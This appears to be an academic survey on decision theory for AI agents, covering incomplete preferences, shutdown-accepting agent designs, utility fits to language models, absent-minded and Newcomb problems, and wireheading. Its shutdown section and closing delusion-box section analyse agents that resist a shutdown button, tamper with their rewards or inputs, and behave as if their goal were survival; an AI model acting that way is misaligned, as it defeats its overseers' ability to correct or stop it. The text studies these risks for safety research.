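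- The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in this state on the next step", or a choice between several such sequences.
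- For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The agent doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rationality. If P is the true probability of a transition, the observer can estimate it with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

This is about 0.06 for a door that opens with probability 0.8 and an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 sub-goals.

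The observer can estimate how often a door opens by asking the agent to choose between two goals, for example that the door opens on at most k of the next 100 attempts or that it opens on more than k. The observer can tell from the agent's first action which goal it is pursuing, and a capable agent pursues the likelier one. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 80, the observer can infer that the door opens about 80 per cent of the time.

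Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses simpler choices. Suppose the door opens with probability 0.8 on each attempt, and an optimal agent can aim either for it to open several times in a row or for it to fail on the next attempt. The agent aims for seven openings in a row, which have a probability of 0.21, over a single failure, which has a probability of 0.2. If it would need eight openings, it aims for the failure instead, because eight have a probability of only 0.17. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.796 and 0.812.

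Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and environment. Richens and colleagues instead infer the environment from the agent's policy and goals. Their assumption about the agent's success links its choices to the real world. Without such a link, a theorem that represents choices by beliefs and utilities can assign both to an agent that acts at random.

In this result, "contain" means only that the policy holds enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. The policy needn't store them in any recognisable form or use them to plan. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability.

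They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of these agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its assumptions.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act at random, as long as δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite goals always achieves at least half the best possible probability of success, but nothing can be learned from its choices. The theorem also holds if the agent can't fully observe its environment, even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because the agent can wander at random after its first choice and still eventually make all the required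 attempts, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities. Random wandering is good enough only because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

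## Incomplete preferences and the argument that rational agents maximise utility

A utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour, so the claim that capable agents maximise expected utility needs more support than a good fit. The usual support, known as the coherence argument, concerns avoidable losses. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

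1. An agent that expected utility maximisation can't represent is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents won't follow dominated strategies.
3. Expected utility maximisation can therefore represent sufficiently capable agents.

Writers on AI risk have often added that such agents would acquire resources and resist shutdown.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not establish premise 1, because it is not about losses and it assumes completeness. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, does concern dominated strategies. It shows that an undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it also assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley concludes that no theorem states premise 1.

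Critics replied that plain-English summaries of theorems always leave out some conditions, and that the theorems do link dominance to expected utility when preferences are complete and transitive. They thereby conceded that the argument depends on completeness.

The remaining way to defend premise 1 is a money pump, which is a series of offers that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with A, it will pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again but less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends completeness, transitivity and independence with such arguments, and continuity with something close to one. The arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so the case for expected utility depends on completeness.

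### Swapping between incomparable options

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or find them incomparable. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer that option, but if the options are incomparable, some small improvements don't. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give the example of someone with no preference between bowling and a picnic. If the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents, the picnic becomes slightly worse, but the person may still have no preference between it and bowling, and this hardly seems irrational.

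They also argue that completeness is too demanding for finite minds, which can't hold preferences over infinitely many outcomes. Gustafsson replies that a preference is only a disposition to rank two options when one compares them. Similarly, a calculator can work out any sum without storing them all. This reply addresses the limits of memory but not the picnic example, where the person has compared the options and still has no ranking.

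The autonomous taxi from the section on Markov rewards can have a similar gap in its preferences, between speed and safety. Let A be the motorway, A− the motorway with a £1 toll, and B the back roads, which are slower but safer. The taxi prefers A to A−, but can't compare B with either of them. A dispatcher has assigned it the motorway and offers to swap that route for the back roads. The taxi doesn't prefer either route to the other, so it may accept. The dispatcher then offers to swap the back roads for the motorway with the toll, and the taxi may accept for the same reason. If it accepts both swaps, it pays £1 for a route that it could have had for nothing.

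The taxi doesn't have to accept either swap, and Gustafsson calls this kind of money pump non-forcing. If the taxi stops after the first swap, the dispatcher has only exchanged one route for another.

Thornley proposes a rule that an agent never choose an option worse than one it previously turned down, which removes even the chance of a loss. Once the taxi has turned down the free motorway, it can't accept the motorway with a toll, so it stays with the back roads.

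The rule never requires the taxi to choose an option when it prefers another available one, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X. The rule would conflict with the taxi's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and a taxi that looked ahead would have kept X.

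The rule makes an agent's choices depend on its history. A taxi that starts with a choice between the back roads and the toll motorway may take either, but one that has already refused the free motorway must take the back roads. The taxi therefore has to remember what it has turned down, much as the robot that should fetch exactly one parcel has to count its fetches.

Bales and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent without such a memory could keep losing money. The agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to improve B to B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again. They suggest that planning ahead or taking past decisions into account might prevent this. Thornley's rule blocks the third swap, because it would leave the agent with A and ten cents less than it started with.

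### A money pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson gives a stronger argument, in which an agent with incomplete preferences has to pay if it is cautious about its own later choices. In the taxi version, the dispatcher announces four offers in advance.

| Offer | If the taxi accepts | If the taxi refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motorway, £1 toll | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Motorway, £2 toll | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Back roads, no toll | Offer 4 |
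| 4 | Back roads, £1 toll | Motorway, no toll |

The taxi can have the free motorway by refusing everything. But it reasons backwards from the end:

- At offer 4 it might go either way, because it can't compare the two routes.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore lead to the back roads with a toll, which is worse than accepting, and could not lead to anything better than accepting. A cautious taxi accepts.
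- At offer 2, the choice is then between a £2 toll on the motorway and the free back roads, and the taxi might go either way.
- At offer 1, refusing could lead to the £2 toll and could not lead to anything better than the £1 toll. The taxi accepts and pays £1.

Thornley's rule changes the reasoning at offer 4. A taxi that has refused the free back roads won't accept them with a toll, so it takes the free motorway. Similarly, a taxi that has refused a £1 toll won't pay £2. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to one of the two free routes, and neither is worse than the motorway with a £1 toll.

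Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because they violate decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. At offer 4 the free back roads are no longer available, so under this principle it is irrelevant that the agent refused them earlier. Gustafsson also considers whether rationality requires following one's plan unless one prefers to deviate. Such a requirement would block the argument for completeness, but Gustafsson can't see what would be irrational about deviating when one has no preference either way.

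This defends premise 1 as a claim about rationality, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. A taxi can follow Thornley's rule because its designer built it in, even if rationality doesn't require it. The taxi then loses money on the four offers only if it pays £1 to guard against a choice it knows it won't make. Gustafsson accepts this and holds that an agent must be cautious even when it is certain how it will break the tie. His position is hard to use for predicting what a capable system will do, since the system would lose money by adopting it.

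### Gains from completing preferences

An agent that no one can exploit may still miss opportunities. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member can veto any change. They argue that the members would do better by making a deal in advance, and that the deal would complete the agent's preferences.

For example, suppose one member of the taxi's committee cares only about time and another only about risk. On half of all days, a shortcut saves three minutes and adds one point of risk. On the other days, a detour adds one minute and removes three points of risk. If each member vetoes whatever it dislikes, the taxi never changes its route.

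| Plan | Average minutes saved | Average risk points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Take only the shortcut | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Take only the detour | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 |

Accepting both is better for each member than refusing both. The taxi would also accept both if it valued a minute at between a third of a point of risk and three points. Taking only the shortcut is best if a minute is worth more than three points, and taking only the detour is best if it is worth less than a third of a point. Refusing both is not the best plan at any exchange rate. In this problem, an agent that never misses a sure gain therefore acts as if it had settled on an exchange rate.

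Petersen (2023) answers in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can collect such gains without completing its preferences if it compares whole plans. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable now and that it did not earlier rank below another such plan. Petersen proves that an agent applying this rule by backward induction never ends up with a plan that it ranks below an available one, even under uncertainty. The preferences don't have to be transitive, but they must not contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. In the example, the rule excludes refusing both and allows the other three plans.

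This reply denies premise 1 even when "dominated" covers missed gains as well as losses. The remaining disagreement is over Wentworth's objection to Petersen that an agent which chooses a plan at the outset behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete. On this view, the rule only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the first moment. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will arrive, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, and it may go to the water next time.

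Wentworth is right about behaviour within a single plan, and an agent whose plan covers its whole existence never makes another. But Petersen is right that the agent's preferences don't determine the exchange rate. This agrees with Nau's result in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms gives a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. We can then describe a planning agent as picking one member of the set for each plan, where its preferences don't determine which one it picks.

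Petersen also examines whether repeated choices gradually close the gaps, a process he calls trammelling. The gaps stay open if an agent discovers unforeseen choices that involve no new options, but new options can effectively close some of them. Suppose, however, that the options fall into separate classes, and that two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class. If preferences are transitive and chance plays no part, the choice between the best options of each class stays open permanently.

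The taxi doesn't meet this condition. The motorway with a £1,000 toll is comparable with the free motorway and is surely worse than the back roads, but the free motorway and the back roads are not comparable with each other. Petersen's bound therefore doesn't apply to the taxi's gaps, although it does apply to some designs for agents that accept shutdown.

There is also no agreed rule for choosing under risk with incomplete preferences. Suppose the taxi must choose between two sealed envelopes. A coin toss decides which one assigns the motorway and which the back roads, and the left one also contains £1. However the coin lands, the choice is between one route plus £1 and the other route, and the taxi has no preference between these. Bales and colleagues defend a principle that therefore allows it to take either envelope. But the left envelope offers the same chances of the same routes plus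 £1, so every utility function in a set like Nau's gives it a higher expected utility. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* favours allowing either choice, while *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires preferring the left envelope.

### Richer outcomes

No utility function over routes and tolls can represent the taxi's preferences. If the taxi's lack of preference meant equal utility, the back roads would have the same utility as both the free motorway and the toll motorway. The free and toll motorways would then have equal utility, but the taxi prefers the free one.

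We can describe outcomes more finely by counting "paying the toll after refusing the free motorway" as a different outcome from "paying the toll". Ranking the first outcome below the back roads explains why a taxi that follows Thornley's rule refuses it. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to care about this difference for its own sake, because the free motorway is gone either way. He acknowledges that his objection restricts what an agent may care about and so goes beyond purely formal decision theory.

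Even if we allow the finer outcomes, the ordering is still incomplete. At the first choice, the taxi can't compare the free motorway with the back roads, and adding a £1 toll to either doesn't give it a preference. To get a utility function, we would have to specify which option the taxi picks when it can't compare them, as the trivial construction from the previous section does for any fixed policy. The history-dependent agent is therefore an expected utility maximiser only in the trivial sense that applies to every agent, which is too weak for the coherence argument.

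### Agents that accept shutdown

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out a theorem that Thornley published in 2024 about an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

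For example, an agent expects to collect ten coins if no one presses the button and six if someone does. The chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it interferes, so interfering raises its average from 8 coins to 9.6. An agent with complete preferences has no incentive to interfere with the button only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, and one extra coin in either outcome would restore the incentive.

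If the two prospects are incomparable, adding a coin to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent wants as many coins as possible for whatever time it runs, but doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Thornley adds a principle for lotteries by which the agent doesn't mind probability shifting from one length to another. If interfering with the button costs one coin, the agent gets nine coins instead of ten in a long run and five instead of six in a short one. Interfering makes it worse off at each length, so it doesn't interfere.

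Trammelling would undermine this design. Wentworth worries that the agent might settle at the start on a plan in which no one presses the button, and then defend that plan against its operators. Petersen agrees that incomplete preferences are not enough and that the agent also needs Thornley's principle for lotteries. Petersen's bound on trammelling fits this case better than the taxi's. If the agent can rank any two histories of the same length but no two of different lengths, then grouping histories by length gives the separate classes that the bound requires.

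Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a related training method in 2026, which Thorstad describes. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the game longer. Their reward pays less for a length that the agent has already chosen often. They scored each agent in two ways:

- Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l). With two possible lengths, it is 1 if they are equally likely and about 0.47 if one has a probability of 0.9.
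- Usefulness is the number of coins collected as a fraction of the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. Thorstad objects that a high usefulness score can hide a large loss. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that is equally likely to play either collects 50.5 coins on average, and one that always extends the game collects 100, yet both score 1 for usefulness. The loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. How much the loss matters depends on why the game gets longer. The design is meant to make the agent give up extra coins that it could get only by evading shutdown, but losing them is a real drawback if its users want it to keep working.

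Thorstad also questions the theorem's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that respects people's wishes might rank a history in which it obeys a request to shut down above one in which it resists. It might also take the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. This approach adds detail to the outcomes and keeps preferences complete. Thornley thinks it is hard to train an aversion to tampering reliably. Thorstad replies that this is hard only if the agent would otherwise ignore requests to shut down.

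### Utility functions fitted to language models

If the coherence argument is right, AI systems' preferences should look more like a utility function as the systems become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that this is happening. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to get a probability for each choice.

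They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

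The fitted utilities had some disturbing implications, such as that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

The low rate of cycles is a real finding, because nothing in the question prevents a model from choosing in circles. Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that completeness emerges with scale, measuring it by how decisively a model chooses. But forced choice imposes the completeness that the fitted utilities display, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. If it can't compare two outcomes but always picks the same one, it looks decisive. If it always picks whichever outcome comes first, averaging over both orders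 gives a probability of 0.5, which looks like indifference.

The Thurstonian model couldn't represent incomparable outcomes even if the data contained them. Suppose A− is a slightly worse version of A, and a language model is equally likely to choose A or B, and equally likely to choose A− or B, but nearly always chooses A over A−. By the formula, the first two results mean that A, A− and B all have the same mean utility, so the language model should choose A over A− only half the time. This pattern would show up as a poor fit, but only if the outcomes included slightly better and worse versions of the same thing.

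The economics paper *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) presents a method that doesn't assume completeness. It gives each alternative an upper and a lower utility, so that some pairs can be incomparable, and derives bounds on both from people's choices. With suitable additional data, the method can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. The paper applies it to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. A comparable test for language models would offer "no preference" as a third answer and check whether small improvements to one option change that answer.

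## Choosing a policy in advance and choosing each action when it comes

A policy fixes in advance what the agent will do in every situation. The agent could instead choose each action when the time comes, by comparing the values of the available actions. The taxi with incomplete preferences could lose money by treating each offer separately, and it avoided the loss by remembering what it had refused. An agent with complete preferences usually needs no such rule, because choosing each action separately leads to the same actions as following the best plan. The two methods can lead to different actions if the agent forgets where it is or if its environment can predict what it will do.

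### Bellman's principle

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman stated the principle behind this agreement. If a policy is optimal from the start, the rest of it is optimal from every state the agent may reach. As in Armstrong's theorems, rewards already received don't affect the ranking of what the agent could do next. So if another policy did better from one of those states, the agent could raise its total by planning to switch to that policy there and changing nothing else, which would mean the original policy wasn't optimal.

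The value of the best policy therefore satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = maxₐ E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The parcel robot with the delivery prize should therefore always carry, whether it decides in advance or thinks again after every jam.

The argument relies on three conditions:

- The agent can see or remember everything that matters about where it is. Otherwise it can't switch policies there and nowhere else.
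- Its preferences stay the same. Suppose an agent divides each reward by one plus the delay in days. It plans to wait for 15 on day 12 instead of taking 10 on day 10, because 15/13 is more than 10/11. On day 10 it takes the 10, because the later reward is then worth only 15/3.
- The environment responds to the agent's actions and not to the policy behind them. Otherwise a change in the policy can also change what each action is worth.

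### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, drop the first condition. In their example, a driver in a bar is planning the way home along a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who passes both can only stay at a motel (payoff 1). The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one, so any plan must treat them alike.

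If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best plan is p = 2/3, which yields 4/3. Always continuing yields 1 and always exiting yields 0.

Now the driver reaches a junction. Someone who follows the plan reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so the driver believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first. Suppose the driver reconsiders and picks a new p for this junction and any later one. The expected payoff is 4p − 3p² from the first junction and 4 − 3p from the second, so the driver maximises

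0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

The maximum is at p = 1/3, where the expected payoff seems to be 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who uses 1/3 at both junctions gets only 1 on average. The driver's preferences haven't changed, and the driver expected to reach a junction.

The driver would revise this choice too. If the driver had been using 1/3 all along, the probability of being at the first junction would be 3/4, and the best p would be 1/2. The only value the driver would not revise in this way is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the plan's.

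In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one junction can choose only the action there, and so should hold behaviour at the other junction fixed at 2/3 and compare the two actions.

| Action now | Payoff at the first junction (probability 3/5) | Payoff at the second junction (probability 2/5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
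| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. The calculation that gave 1/3 double-counted the harm of continuing at the second junction, once for a driver at the second junction and again for a driver at the first who was choosing for both.

Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same check in their original paper, but only as one of several possible assumptions. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when identical circumstances will recur. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the check to justify deviating from the plan, but it has less force against the plan itself, because a driver who keeps to the plan behaves the same way at both junctions.

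The 3/5 is also open to dispute, because it counts junctions rather than journeys. Aumann and colleagues defend this way of counting in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) with the example of a car that leaves at each junction with probability 1/2. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits. Before the trip, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so a ticket bought then loses $5 on average. A passenger who buys a ticket at every junction gains $5 per trip on average, because every winning trip has two tickets. The right probability for betting at a junction is therefore 1/3, although the passenger has learned nothing new.

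Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox disappears if the driver counts journeys instead. This would make the probability of being at the first junction 2/3 under the best plan. But a driver who holds that probability fixed while choosing one p for both junctions still departs from the plan, this time by choosing p = 5/12. The conflict disappears if the driver recalculates the probability for each p considered, because the value at a junction then equals the value in the bar.

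Aumann and colleagues' test confirms the best plan but can't always identify it, because, as the LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out, several policies may pass. For example, if the payoffs are changed to 1, 0 and 3, always continuing is best and yields 3, but always exiting passes too. A driver who always exits must be at the first junction, where continuing just this once would lead to the second exit and a payoff of 0 instead of 1. With the original payoffs and no way to randomise, neither action passes, although continuing is the better plan. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this version the most paradoxical and see no reason to assume that a rational agent can randomise.

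### Environments that predict the agent

An agent with a perfect memory has a similar problem if the environment reacts to its policy. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the agent can take either an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if it predicted two-boxing.

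Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, extend MDPs to cover such cases by letting rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy as well as the action. In their version of the problem, the transparent box holds 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the opaque box holds 10 with probability q. One-boxing is then worth 10q on average and two-boxing 10q + 5, so two-boxing is worth 5 more under every policy. But the average reward of the policy is

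q × 10q + (1 − q)(10q + 5) = 5 + 5q,

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. Bellman's equation fails, because the best policy always takes the action with the lower value.

Bell and colleagues expect milder forms of this dependence to be common. Suppose a company tests self-driving cars by choosing a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know the day's style, so the test measures only the effect of the cars' actions. Once people know the cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, which would make careful driving slower and less safe than it was in the test.

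Most of Bell and colleagues' results concern value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate more and more often. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is one of the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

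Suppose a learner one-boxes 95 per cent of the time and experiments with two-boxing otherwise. Its estimates approach 9.5 for one-boxing and 14.5 for two-boxing, so it switches to one-boxing only 5 per cent of the time. The estimates then fall to 0.5 and 5.5. Two-boxing still looks better, so the learner keeps doing it and gets about half the reward it had before. A learner that happened to one-box first and never experimented could keep getting 10, but only because it would never learn the reward for two-boxing.

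A learner may also fail to settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where it predicts the agent will be. The best policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't follow this policy. The city it favours becomes the more dangerous one, so it keeps switching. In experiments with a variant of this problem, learners did settle on the best policy if they spread their choices more evenly and shifted slowly enough towards the action with the highest estimated value. Bell and colleagues also construct an environment in which even these learners almost surely never settle.

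A predictor can make it impossible for an agent to expect to choose well. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, imagines an agent that must choose one of n opaque boxes and isn't certain which it will choose. A predictor knows the probability that the agent assigns to choosing each box, and puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n. There is always at least one such box. The agent can work out which box holds the prize, but it assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to choosing a different one.

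With two boxes, for example, an agent that expects to choose the first with probability 0.7 knows that the prize is in the second. If it were more likely to choose the second, the prize would be in the first. The best policy against this predictor is still to choose each of the n boxes with probability 1/n, which wins with probability 1/n.

As Hoang explains, the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, the theoretical agent that Wyeth and Hutter extended, because AIXI's environments receive its actions but have no access to its policy. The expected reward for an action therefore can't depend on how likely AIXI was to take it. The same is true in an ordinary MDP. In an embedded agent's environment, however, something may be able to examine the agent and predict its choices. The agent may also be able to alter its own inputs, but prediction causes these problems even if the agent can't do that.

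### Evaluating policies and evaluating acts

Causal decision theory evaluates acts by what they cause. Its best argument in Newcomb's problem is that the predictor has already filled the boxes, so the agent can no longer influence what they contain. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

Those who evaluate policies reply that with a reliable predictor, one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. An agent that could fix its behaviour before the prediction would choose to one-box. The LessWrong post on the driver defends updateless decision theory, under which an agent works out the best policy from the starting point and then carries it out. A driver who does this doesn't need to know the probability of being at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein, who offer no resolution of the paradox, also call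 commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

A causal decision theorist can agree that one should commit to one-boxing before the prediction, since the commitment causes the million to be there. "In advance" must then mean before the predictor gathers its evidence. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that if the predictor used the agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory would recommend two-boxing from any later point of view. Both sides recommend one-boxing for a designer who writes the policy before anyone predicts it, but they disagree about an agent that first faces the choice after the prediction.

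Cooper and colleagues also ask whether evaluating acts can lead to the best policy. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Suppose the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. One-boxing causes a gain of $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and a loss of $1,000 if it isn't, so one-boxing is better by $499,500 on average.

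This idea extends to environments that depend on the policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is smooth enough, the best policy always passes the act-by-act test, provided the agent forms its beliefs by counting simulations much as the driver counts junctions. But bad policies can pass too, because a policy passes whenever no small shift of probability towards any action would raise its value as judged in advance.

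In one example, Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin Theodora, who faces the same choice about her. Theodora has to choose twice, without remembering the first time, and Dorothea benefits only if Theodora stays silent both times. Theodora behaves like someone who runs three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion and follows the majority five times in six. Dorothea therefore believes with probability 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations. Three policies pass the test: staying silent with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Staying silent with probability 0.88 is the best possible policy, with an expected utility of about 2.2, and 0.36 is the worst, at about 1.7.

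The method fails when a tiny change in the policy can greatly change the environment. Cooper and colleagues report that in some cases of this kind, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation will always make the best policy pass. Hoang's predictor reacts this abruptly, because an arbitrarily small change in a probability can move the prize to another box.

Bell and colleagues suggest that learning a value for each policy, instead of each action, would in principle avoid the failures they found, but they don't know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that plans to maximize its lowest expected reward across a set of possible environments.

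Searching for the best policy can take a lot of computation. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that for forgetful agents like the driver, it is NP-complete to decide whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short by a fixed margin. Standard optimisation methods are better suited to finding policies that pass the act-by-act test, but as Dorothea's example shows, such a policy may be the worst one available.

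## Reward signals and utility functions for an agent that can be switched off or alter its inputs

An agent that is part of its environment may be able to alter its own inputs, and someone may switch it off. In both cases it matters whether the agent maximises a reward signal or a utility function. Armstrong's theorems translate between rewards and utilities, but the rewards in those theorems are numbers that a fixed rule assigns to each history, whereas a reward signal is a physical input that the agent may be able to change.

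Much of the theory concerns AIXI, the theoretical agent from earlier sections, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and which no computer can run exactly. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know its environment, so it considers every computable one. Each environment starts with a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 110. AIXI predicts its percepts with the weighted mixture of environments, updates the weights as percepts arrive, and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

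### Three objectives that agree until the agent interferes

An agent like AIXI can maximise the rewards in its percepts, a utility function over its history of actions and observations, or a utility function over the state of the world, which it estimates with a model. Suppose the parcel robot has one step left, after which a camera in the office sends it a picture. A circuit gives a reward of 1 if the picture shows the parcel and 0 otherwise. While the camera and the circuit work, the picture shows the parcel, and the reward is 1, exactly when the parcel is in the office. Each policy then has the same expected value under all three objectives.

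This agreement has to hold for everything the robot could do, not only what it has done so far. That includes playing an old picture of a delivered parcel into the camera feed or overwriting the reward in its memory, if the robot can do either.

| Action | Reward received | Utility of the picture | Utility of the parcel's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the parcel | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Play an old picture | 1 | 1 | 0 |
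| Overwrite the reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers call this kind of shortcut wireheading, after experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954. Their rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model an agent's ability to alter its inputs as a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. With each action, the agent can send the box a program that turns the world's output into what the agent observes.

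An agent that maximises reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be its probability for this, and let r be the average reward it could earn without the box in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least p, because the agent can set its reward to the maximum of 1. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box if

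p > 1/(2 − r).

If it could earn 0.8 honestly, a probability of 84 per cent is enough.

A utility function over observations doesn't prevent this. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that wants certain observations will use the box to produce them, because this is quicker than acting on the world to get them. An agent that wants to predict its inputs will use it to make them predictable. Of the four agents they consider, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

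They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the code is either the original or a replacement that always gets a reward of 0, and the box can change the reward while leaving the agent's view of the world intact. The original agent does best by setting its reward to 1 and keeping its code unchanged for as long as possible. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, whatever task its designer meant to reward. This argument concerns agents that maximise reward by definition, and whether training with rewards produces such agents is a separate question.

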